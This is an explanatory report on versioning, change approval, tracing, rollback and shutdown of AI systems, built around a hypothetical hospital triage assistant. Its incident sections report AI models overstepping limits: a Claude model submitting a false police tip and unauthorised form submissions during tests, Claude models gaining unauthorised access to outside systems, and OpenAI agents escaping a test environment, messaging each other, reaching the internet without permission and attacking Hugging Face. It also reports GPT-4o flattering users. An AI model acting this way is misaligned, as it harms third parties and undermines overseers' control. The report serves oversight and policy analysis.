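
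Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% above. This only partly answers the criticism, because many of the added numbers were probably easy to identify as composite. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March.

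The programming result also has a simple explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge could not run code with those marks in it. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% of the March ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Fine-tuning, a comparatively cheap round of further training, can change behaviour a great deal while capability stays about the same. For a product built on the model, a change in behaviour can be as harmful as a loss of capability. Suppose A's software reads the first word of each reply as the urgency rating and treats anything unreadable as "can wait". A few new formatting marks in front of that word would send every patient to the waiting room, even if the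 model had become better at recognising heart attacks.

Both models are long out of date, but the problem remains. Developers of hosted models now commonly offer dated snapshots as well as a general name that points to the newest version, and a careful customer chooses the snapshot. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and developers still retire old ones, so A can only postpone a change of model. A can also check B's claims by sending the same 1,000 urgent test cases every night. A jump from about 10 misses to about 30 would stand out, but A would not detect a change that affects only patients unlike those in its test cases.

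### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them. The model had kept the same name through five major updates in less than a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the latest update also made the model more likely to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. A triage assistant with this eagerness to please, usually called sycophancy, might agree with a patient who insists that the pressure in his chest is only indigestion.

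The update combined several changes, including newer data and an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the version because of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, since people often give high ratings to someone who agrees with them.

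The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had used at least three different systems called GPT-4o. Sunday's change did not alter the weights, so a record that listed only the model would not have shown it.

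OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to let behavioural problems block a launch when the measurements look good. The case is also a good argument for recording objections, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had. An inspector who saw only the test results would have found nothing wrong with the update.

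### Learning, fine-tuning and memory

A dated snapshot stays the same until its developer retires it. If the triage assistant instead adjusted its weights every night, with a separate copy for each of the 40 hospitals, A would create 40 versions a day, or 14,600 a year. A could easily hash them all, but could not examine each one as thoroughly as a normal release. It could instead treat each night's update as a candidate that replaces the running version only after passing a fixed set of tests.

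A hospital that fine-tunes B's model on its own notes also creates a new version, even if it keeps using B's name. Full fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore their hash. Another method, which takes less computation, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small file of adjustments called an adapter. The hash of the original weights still matches, so the manifest must also list the adapter to identify the right model.

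Agents with lasting memory are the hardest case. Suppose the assistant can write notes for later conversations, and it notes that the nurses at one hospital dislike false alarms. It may then rate chest pain lower at that hospital, even though none of the files A supplied have changed. The note acts as an extra instruction that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI saw cases where users' stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

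The memory should count as part of the version. Company A would log each note with its time and origin, so that an investigator could reconstruct what was in memory when the assistant advised a particular patient. If A goes back to an earlier release, it also has to decide what to do with the notes, because otherwise the old program will read what the new one wrote.

### When a change needs fresh approval

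Requiring outside approval for every edit would delay corrections, but if no edits needed approval, hospitals would soon be using a different version from the one approved. Lawmakers have tried several ways of deciding which edits need approval.

#### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider settled in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

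Release 3.2 would probably count as a substantial change. Suppose A's original assessment allowed edits to the instructions and filter as long as the miss rate stayed below 1.5%. The release's miss rate is 3%, so it is outside the plan, and A can hardly assume the assistant is still accurate enough. But A knows this only because it measured the miss rate. The definition depends on a change's effects, so a company that tests carelessly may sincerely believe that none of its changes are substantial.

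The rule is harder to apply if B makes the change. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that retraining a model can change clinically relevant behaviour without any action by the hospital. They conclude that the monitoring and control of changes must be divided between the model's developer, the system's provider and the hospital. If the hospital itself substantially modifies the assistant, it takes on the duties of a provider.

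#### One-third of the training compute

The EU uses a different test for companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Such a company may become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own modification, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

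If B trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its notes might use 10²⁰, which is 100,000 times less. A gap this large makes the threshold easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers drastically with far less computation than the original training. The guideline makes most sense as a way to spare small companies the duties of a model developer. Whether the fine-tuned model is safe for triage is still a question for the high-risk rules.

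#### Approval in advance in the United States

American device makers can have changes approved in advance through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the maker describe the planned changes, set out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess their benefits and risks. A change that follows the authorised plan needs no new submission.

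One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the triage assistant. The maker of software that monitors intensive-care patients wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. Company A's original sensitivity is 99%. If A set the margin at half a percentage point, release 3.2 would fail because its sensitivity is 97%. A would need about 3,200 urgent test cases to have an 80% chance of passing even a release exactly as sensitive as the original, if it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing one whose true sensitivity is 98.5%.

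The comparison with the original device matters. If A could instead compare each release with the one before, ten releases that each added half a percentage point to the miss rate would raise it from 1% to 6% without breaking the rule.

Some changes fall outside any such plan. In another example, a maker wants to offer patients a skin-lesion program that the FDA authorised for healthcare providers. This change brings new risks and needs a new submission. The same would presumably apply if A offered its assistant to people at home. The FDA will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically or that differ between hospitals, but it suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go.

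The maker chooses its own methods when it writes the plan, but it must then follow them as it would a prescriptive rule. In an FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The company needs a new submission, even though the FDA had already authorised the modification.

Makers have used such plans, but rarely. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The update had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The researchers could not say why the other devices had none.

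A company has to know in advance what it will want to change, which is likely to be difficult. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this point about a plan to bring the same mechanism into EU device law. It also notes that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, even though such a model gradually becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. Strict approval rules can therefore affect how a model is engineered even when they don't mention engineering.

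#### Software identification numbers for vehicles

Carmakers face the same problem whenever they update cars already on the road. UN Regulation 156 is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software complies, and keeps complying, with its type approval (Zastrow 2021). For this purpose, a manufacturer can give the approved software identification numbers called RXSWINs, each covering the software relevant to one UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so its number is RX79SWIN, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of RXSWIN format*.

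According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the manufacturer must assess whether each update changes an approved state. The software identification number changes only if the update requires a new or extended approval. Intecs Solutions (2021) adds that the manufacturer must protect this number and make it readable from the vehicle, and that the car must restore its functions if a wireless update fails.

A hash changes with any edit, even to a comma, while the RXSWIN changes only when an edit affects the approval. Company A could use both, showing an approval number on the nurse's screen and recording the manifest's hash in the logs.

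| Rule | What has consequences | What it leaves to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification | An unplanned change affects compliance, or the purpose changes | The design, and which changes to plan for |
| One-third guideline | A modification of a model uses a large amount of computation | The data and method of the modification |
| FDA change control plan | A significant change is outside the plan or fails its tests | The changes and tests, until the FDA authorises the plan |
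| UN Regulation 156 | An update affects an approved function | How to write the software and divide it into parts |

The vehicle rule would be hard to apply to AI models because it relies on separating functions. A carmaker can often show that a radio update doesn't affect the steering, because different programs run them. Company B's model uses one set of weights for everything. Retraining it to improve its French may also change how it rates chest pain, and the company has to test the new version to find out.

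## Tracing components, users and actions

If the triage assistant starts rating chest pain too low after an update from company B, company A needs to know where the fault came from and which hospitals have it. Version manifests help, but each covers only one company's product. Tracing links the records of different companies. Backward tracing means finding what went into a system, and forward tracing means finding who has it. Action tracing means finding the system that caused an event, such as a strange message on a website.

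### One step back, one step forward

European food law offers a simple model for tracing products backward and forward. Under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), a food business must be able to name everyone who supplied it with food or ingredients and every business it supplied, and must give this information to the authorities on demand. A bakery has to know which mill supplied its flour and which shops sell its bread, but not which farmers grew the wheat. If the flour is contaminated, inspectors can follow the records from one business to the next.

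This approach is known as "one step back, one step forward". The Standing Committee on the Food Chain and Animal Health's *Guidance on the Implementation of Articles 11, 12, 14, 17, 18, 19* (2010) notes that Article 18 sets a goal without prescribing how to reach it. Businesses should at least record names, addresses, products and dates, and quantities where appropriate. Batch numbers and records of which incoming batches went into which outgoing ones are optional. A bakery that uses flour from two mills can therefore comply without recording which flour went into which loaves, but if one mill's flour turns out to be unsafe, the bakery may have to withdraw all of them. The law also treats a whole batch as unsafe if part of it is, unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest is unsafe.

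The committee is modest about the benefits: traceability helps to contain a problem but does not make food safe.

The food rule would require A, in the case of the triage assistant, to name B and the 40 hospitals. Naming them is easy but not enough, because B sells many snapshots and changes them often. The rule would also have to require the version, which is the closest thing AI has to a batch number.

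### A fault in company B's update

Suppose B is about to retire its February snapshot. Company A issues release 3.4, which differs from 3.3 only in using B's June snapshot, and moves 12 hospitals to it first. Ten days later, one of those hospitals reports that the assistant rated two heart attack patients as able to wait.

| What A needs to know | Who has the record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which release advised the two patients? | A, in its consultation log | 3.4 |
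| What changed in that release? | A, in its manifests | Only B's snapshot |
| What changed in the snapshot? | B, in its training records | B added notes bought from a chain of clinics |
| Which companies use the snapshot? | B, in its customer accounts | A and 14 others |
| Which hospitals run release 3.4? | A, in its deployment list | 12 of the 40 |

The two cases alone don't show that the update is at fault. An average hospital has 50 urgent patients in ten days. At the old miss rate of 1%, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of 12 hospitals would have two or more misses in that time. Company A therefore runs its 2,000 urgent test cases on both snapshots and finds 20 misses with February's and 80 with June's.

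At a miss rate of 4%, the assistant has missed about 24 of the 600 urgent patients in the 12 hospitals, instead of 6. The logs let A search for the missed patients among 30,000 consultations instead of the 100,000 from all 40 hospitals. The batch presumption from food law makes sense here too, so A should treat all 12 hospitals as affected, even though some will have noticed nothing, and B should warn the other 14 companies.

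### Bills of materials

Tracing a component by telephone would take too long in a supply chain with hundreds of parts. Software makers use a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's parts. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used part, a program can search these lists for every product that contains it.

The two most common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 introduced separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX can also describe both. Friedman and Leiserson write in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) that both projects have made significant progress, but that practical use is still at an early stage and many kinds of data remain poorly defined.

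CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued in July with partners in several countries, covers software in general. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, adds that AI systems may need additional elements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed a set of these in May. Its list has 50 elements in seven groups, including each model's producer, version, hash and lineage, meaning the earlier models from which the producer fine-tuned or distilled it. For each dataset, the working group suggests recording where the data came from, how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it, and, if it is synthetic, how the developer made it.

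In the example, B's dataset record would name the chain of clinics, and a link marked "derived from" would connect the June snapshot to its predecessor. A program can follow these links in both directions, from a bad dataset to the products that depend on it or from a product back to its data.

The G7 list is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson object that "minimum elements" that nobody has to meet cannot serve as a minimum. They also object that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. An author who lacks a model's file may also enter its hash as unknown. Company A would have to do this for B's model, the most important part of its product.

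The AI Act requires much of the information found in a bill of materials, though not the bill itself. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets and their provenance, and test procedures. Providers must keep it for ten years. It is mainly for authorities and conformity assessors and need not be machine-readable, so a hospital could not use it to check automatically whether its systems contain a faulty component. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 list could help companies meet some of their duties under the Act.

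### What a signature proves

Somebody could replace a model file between the developer and the customer, or edit the bill of materials that comes with it. Digital signatures protect against both. The developer computes a hash of the weights and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. The G7 group recommends that authors sign the bill of materials in the same way.

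A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show whether the model is safe or the list is complete, because a developer can sign a false list. The signature is also of little use to A, which never receives B's weights. B could attach a signed statement to every reply, naming the snapshot that produced it. This would give A good evidence in a dispute, but A would still have to trust B to name the right snapshot.

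### Recovering a model's ancestry

The companies that use B's hosted model have accounts, so B can list them. If B had published the weights, anyone could have trained them further and released the result with a new name and a different hash. *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that the descriptions developers publish with their models may not name the base model.

Several research groups therefore look for traces of ancestry in the model itself. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two sets of weights. In the networks it studies, each block adds its result to its input. Training leaves a similar pattern in these networks even when they are unrelated, so the method subtracts this pattern and compares what remains.

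In their benchmarks, which used GPT-2 and a simpler kind of network, the score perfectly separated independent models from descendants, including fine-tuned, pruned and compressed versions. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, was 1.0, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They also correctly classified ten public models from the LLaMA-2 family, three as related and seven as unrelated.

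This is promising, but ten models is a very small sample. A test that wrongly flagged a third of unrelated models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing all seven. A regulator would want to see hundreds of models tested, preferably including some whose owners had tried to hide the connection, before it ordered a company to withdraw a model on this evidence.

A recall also requires knowing which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) determines this using a third model from the same family. When two companies separately fine-tune the same parent, its weights usually move in nearly unrelated directions. The angle between the two children is therefore almost 90° when measured from the parent, while the angle between the parent and one child is much smaller when measured from the other child, about 45° if both children moved equally far. Some models have several parents,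 because developers can merge weights from different sources. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistical test that returns a set of likely ancestors and includes all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence.

All of this is harder if the suspect model is hosted and outsiders can only send it questions. *Stemma* (2026) sorts a model's answers into a limited number of decisions and checks whether the suspect has inherited the source's pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data. Developers shuffle their examples at random, and later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. A model that shows stronger traces of the examples that came late in B's training probably descends from B's model, because an unrelated model should not show a pattern that depends on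 B's random order.

### Distilled models, blended data and trade secrets

A developer can also train a new model on an existing model's answers. This is called distillation, and it copies no weights. Thakur and Khoury's score correctly separates distilled models from true descendants, but a fault can be inherited either way. If company D trains a small model on B's answers about chest pain, D's model may also learn to underrate heart attacks, and a search for B's weights would not find D's model. The G7 list has a place for models used in distillation, but the entry depends on D's honesty. D may not know that it trained on B's answers, since text from the web now includes a lot of AI output.

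The training data causes a different problem. B's records show that it bought notes from a chain of clinics, but B cannot identify which part of the weights came from them. Every training example influences the finished model to some extent. To show that the notes caused the fault, B would have to repeat at least the last stage of training without them and compare the results. Deleting the notes from the dataset would not repair the existing model. Dataset records are still useful because B can use them to identify suspect models and needs them to make the comparison.

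B may also want to keep its data sources secret from competitors. The food rule handles this fairly well because each company only has to know its direct suppliers and customers. B can tell A which snapshot it used and name the clinics only to the authorities. But tracing is slower because an investigator has to ask one company after another. A single company with poor records can also end the search. Food law also doesn't bind businesses abroad. An importer has to name the foreign exporter, but EU law doesn't require the exporter to name its own suppliers.

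### When a list of parts restricts the parts

Developers might object that a duty to list components is a first step towards regulating them. The G7 list does allow for engineering details such as a model's architecture, its size and the reinforcement learning method that the developer used.

Requiring a company to record its model's architecture, such as "transformer", doesn't dictate which architecture it uses. But a recording requirement can limit a company's choice of components when it lacks the information to fill in a field. Suppose a company wants to switch to an open-weight model whose maker has never named the base model. If the law accepts "unknown", the company can use the model, and an inspector can see what information is missing. If the law demands a complete entry, the company cannot use the model, however well it performs. That may be a sensible rule for emergency medicine,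 but lawmakers should defend it as a restriction on components.

Some pressure is less direct. The "security controls" entry gives examples such as training against hostile inputs and filtering inputs and outputs. An official who finds the entry blank will probably ask why, and after a few of these conversations the examples may become requirements in practice. Customers can also use a list to exclude suppliers, for instance because of the country where a model was trained.

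To find the affected hospitals, A needs only a few of the 50 elements, mainly the producer, version and parent of each model and the identity of its datasets. The architecture matters when someone finds a flaw common to one design. That is a good reason to record it, but a weaker reason to require companies to do so. Friedman and Leiserson warn that companies may spend too much on collecting data that does little to manage risk. A short compulsory list that allowed "unknown" as an answer outside the riskiest uses would interfere least with engineering.

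### From an action to a system

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The Act prescribes specific log entries only for certain biometric systems, so A can largely decide what to record about a consultation. A useful log would contain the time, the hospital, the manifest's hash, what the patient wrote, the rating and the nurse's final decision. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

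A log is useful only if somebody reads it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of the pages belonged to a police site that collects tips. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which described seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website had given no description.

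The police could not have traced the tip because the model had left the name and contact fields blank. The notification also went to spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic had a transcript of the test but had not looked at it. It began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving supposedly less risky ones until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and on 7 October told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

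Anthropic said it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review. But according to the police, the company had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it could probably have sent a short warning then. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, the police's spam filter and review procedures kept it minimal. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, and Novaknown cites a report that 19 of them date from August. If Anthropic had found the false tip within days, it might have stopped its models from submitting forms before August.

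Article 12 would probably not have applied, because this was a developer's internal test and not a high-risk system on the EU market. A duty to keep logs would have made little difference anyway, since Anthropic already had the logs.

Reading every log is a huge task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that group in August, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. A developer that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost the evidence of that incident.

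Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the flagged ones. The search found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the false tip, so even a very large search for one kind of misconduct may miss another kind.

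### Identifiers for agents

Investigators could trace AI agents faster if the agents identified themselves. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, recommends that policymakers support persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. The paper is about the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After the intrusion, OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its own models had escaped from a test.

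An identifier is persistent if an agent keeps it from one visit to the next, and verifiable if the website can check that it is genuine. For example, the developer could sign a number that the agent attaches to each request and the website stores. If something goes wrong, the website's owner contacts the developer, who looks up the model, version and instructions in its logs. The website only has to know who the developer is, and the developer knows its customer, much as in the food supply chain. The user's name can stay private unless an authority has grounds to ask for it.

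With such a system, the Philadelphia site could have rejected Claude's tip automatically or marked it as coming from an AI. The police could have called Anthropic the same week. But the site's software would have had to check for identifiers, and a scheme limited to critical infrastructure might not have covered a tip form.

Identifiers are much less effective against agents that nobody controls. A criminal running an open-weight model can leave the identifier out, and so might an agent that has escaped from its developer's test environment. A website could turn away every visitor without an identifier, but then people would have to prove that they are human, often by giving up some privacy. Some websites, such as a murder tip line, also have good reasons to accept anonymous messages. Identifiers would help mainly with mistakes by companies that cooperate, as Anthropic eventually did in Philadelphia.

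When several companies are involved, it also matters which one issues the identifier. If A's assistant one day books appointments by itself, the booking system should probably receive an identifier issued by A, because A wrote the instructions and knows which hospital it is serving. A would then have to log which of B's snapshots was running at the time.

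## The ability to stop, roll back or recall a system

Once company A has traced a fault to one release, it has to limit the harm, and switching the assistant off is only one way to do that. The table lists seven actions, ordered roughly from brief and reversible to permanent.

| Action | In the triage example | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | A lets the assistant see only a quarter of the patients | The assistant, at lower volume |
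| Suspend an account | A cuts off one hospital that put the assistant on its public website | The other 39 hospitals |
| Roll back | A replaces release 3.2 with release 3.1 | The whole service, with any old faults |
| Stop | A ends all consultations, or B switches its model off | Triage by nurses alone |
| Withdraw | A supplies no new hospitals | The assistant in the 40 hospitals that have it |
| Recall | A disables the assistant in all 40 hospitals or takes back installed copies | A's own files |
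| Delete | B destroys every copy of the weights it holds | Only the records |

Rolling back a system can be safer than switching it off. Release 3.2 of the assistant misses six urgent patients a day, up from two under release 3.1. If nurses working alone would miss 3% of urgent patients, switching the assistant off would still leave the 40 hospitals with six misses a day. Going back to release 3.1 would reduce that to two.

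Rollback works only if the old version still runs. Company A, for example, cannot go back from release 3.4 to 3.3 once Company B has retired the February snapshot that 3.3 needs. A law that requires Company A to be able to roll back must therefore also require Company B to keep old snapshots available for a stated period. Rollback can be slow even when the old version is available. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

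The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* defines the two legal terms in the list. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure meant to return a system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. For a hosted product, stopping the system can be enough for a recall, because A can disable the assistant everywhere from its own computers. If the hospitals had installed the software themselves, A would have to reach each of them.

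Both definitions refer to AI systems, which leaves it unclear what recalling a model means. This matters in practice because Constantin (2026) reports, in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to make companies withdraw or recall general-purpose models. B's June snapshot is in 15 companies' products, and B can disable the model in all of them but cannot take back the products.

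Deletion is the only action that nobody can reverse, and it can destroy evidence. A developer can instead disable a model but keep its weights, so that investigators can still run it in isolation to find out why it acted as it did. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model involved and barred researchers from ordinary access, according to an update to the company's first disclosure, OpenAI (2026).

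### Stop buttons and full shutdown

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider can build the control into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article sets no time limit for bringing the system to a halt.

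A safe state is harder to define for the triage assistant than for a machine that can simply stand still. In the earlier example about formatting marks, A's software treats any reply it cannot read as "can wait". If it treats a missing reply the same way and B's model stops answering, it sends everyone to the waiting room, including about eight urgent patients an hour, whereas release 3.2 takes two days to cause eight extra misses. A safe halt would mark every open consultation as unrated and call a nurse.

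California's legislature passed a broader duty in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would at first have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as ending the model's training, its operation if the developer controls it, and the operation of every derivative the developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned versions and combinations with other software.

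The Californian clause would have covered models that a company uses only for research, which Article 14 generally does not. It would also have required the developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown and, when ordering one, to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill did not define "promptly", and "controlled by a developer" is vague when a model runs on someone else's computers. If the developer can technically disable a copy at a cloud company, it probably controls that copy. If it can only ask the cloud company to switch the copy off, lawyers could argue either way.

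Newsom has since returned to the idea. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, he asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026).

### Stopping a model that runs in many places

Suppose B discovers that its June snapshot is dangerous and has to stop it everywhere. The snapshot runs on B's own computers, in the data centres of C, a cloud company that resells access to it, and inside the products of A and 14 other companies.

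B first has to list every running copy and every spare. Large online services usually keep spare copies that start automatically when the main ones fail. The software that manages them may treat a deliberate shutdown as a failure and start the spares, so B has to turn off the automatic start before it stops any copies.

Next, B refuses new requests, which is quick and easy to reverse. It then has to decide whether to interrupt work in progress. If a triage consultation lasts five minutes, about 35 patients are in the middle of one at any moment. B can let these consultations finish unless the replies are the danger. An agent is harder to stop cleanly. Cutting it off while it is changing hospital records may leave them half changed, but letting it finish gives it more time to do damage. B also has to revoke the agent's passwords and access keys and cancel any programs it has scheduled, because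 these can remain active after the model has stopped.

B's own switch may not stop the copies at C, because C's engineers run them. B needs someone at C who can be reached at any hour and a contract that obliges C to act at once. Throttling the copies needs the same arrangements, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to slow and suspend systems as well as shut them down.

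The effects then spread to the customers. If triage by hand takes a nurse five minutes longer per patient, the 40 hospitals together need about 833 extra nursing hours a day, or about 21 hours each. That is nearly one additional nurse around the clock at every hospital. Another customer may have set its software to switch to a different company's model whenever B's is unavailable. Its service would continue, but possibly with a model that nobody has tested for the job.

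Some organisations will not know that they depend on B. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says that large companies do not always know when a supplier turns on an AI function in software they already use. She also says that some companies now ask for kill-switch provisions in their contracts because they have no direct access to a supplier's system. Such a contract gives a hospital the right to have the system stopped, but A and B still need the technical means to stop it.

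Finally, B has to confirm that the snapshot has stopped. It can send test requests by every route a customer might use and check C's records for new replies. B should also decide in advance who may approve a restart and what evidence they need, because customer complaints will quickly create commercial pressure to restart.

### How much harm happens before the stop

A fault causes harm from the moment it starts until the last copy stops. If the rate of harm is constant, the total is

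harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

Release 3.2 makes the hospitals miss four extra patients a day. Suppose A takes ten days to notice, because each hospital sees only a few cases, and two more days to decide what to do. In those twelve days the hospitals miss 4 × 12 = 48 extra patients. If switching releases then takes an hour, that hour adds 4 ÷ 24, or less than 0.2 of a patient. On the earlier assumptions about how often nurses correct a wrong rating and how often a delay in treatment does lasting damage, one or two of the 48 would suffer such damage.

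| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Stop | Extra missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 days | 2 days | 1 hour | 48.2 |
| Faster switch | 10 days | 2 days | 15 minutes | 48.0 |
| Test every night | 1 day | 2 days | 1 hour | 12.2 |
| Test every night, automatic rollback | 1 day | none | 1 hour | 4.2 |

A law that requires A to switch off within 15 minutes would therefore barely help these patients. The nightly run of 1,000 urgent test cases would prevent three-quarters of the harm. Stopping quickly matters more when a system does a lot of harm per minute. An agent with access to a payment system could empty thousands of accounts during the hour that A spends changing releases.

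The formula also assumes a constant rate. If the rate rises, the total is the sum of the harm over each short interval, and most of it comes at the end. If the rate doubles every day, stopping one day earlier prevents about half the harm.

Companies can easily rehearse the wrong part of this process. A drill that begins with the order to stop measures only the last hour of a problem that lasted 12 days. A more informative drill would begin with a fault that the staff do not expect, for example a planted result in which the nightly test shows 30 misses instead of ten. The organisers would then record

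- how long it takes until someone notices, and until a person with the authority to act knows,
- how long that person takes to decide,
- when the last copy stops, including copies at C,
- when every hospital has a nurse doing triage by hand,
- how many patients receive a wrong rating or none during the change, and
- how long a safe restart takes.

A system has stopped only when its last copy has stopped. If B's own computers stop after five minutes and C's after 50, B has failed a 15-minute requirement, even if most of its customers were safe within five. To avoid endangering patients, A can rehearse the live part in one hospital at a time with extra nurses on duty, but this will not show whether A's staff could cope with calls from 40 hospitals at once.

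### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Forlini (2026) reports the contact on 17 July in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

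| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents are again exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
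| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
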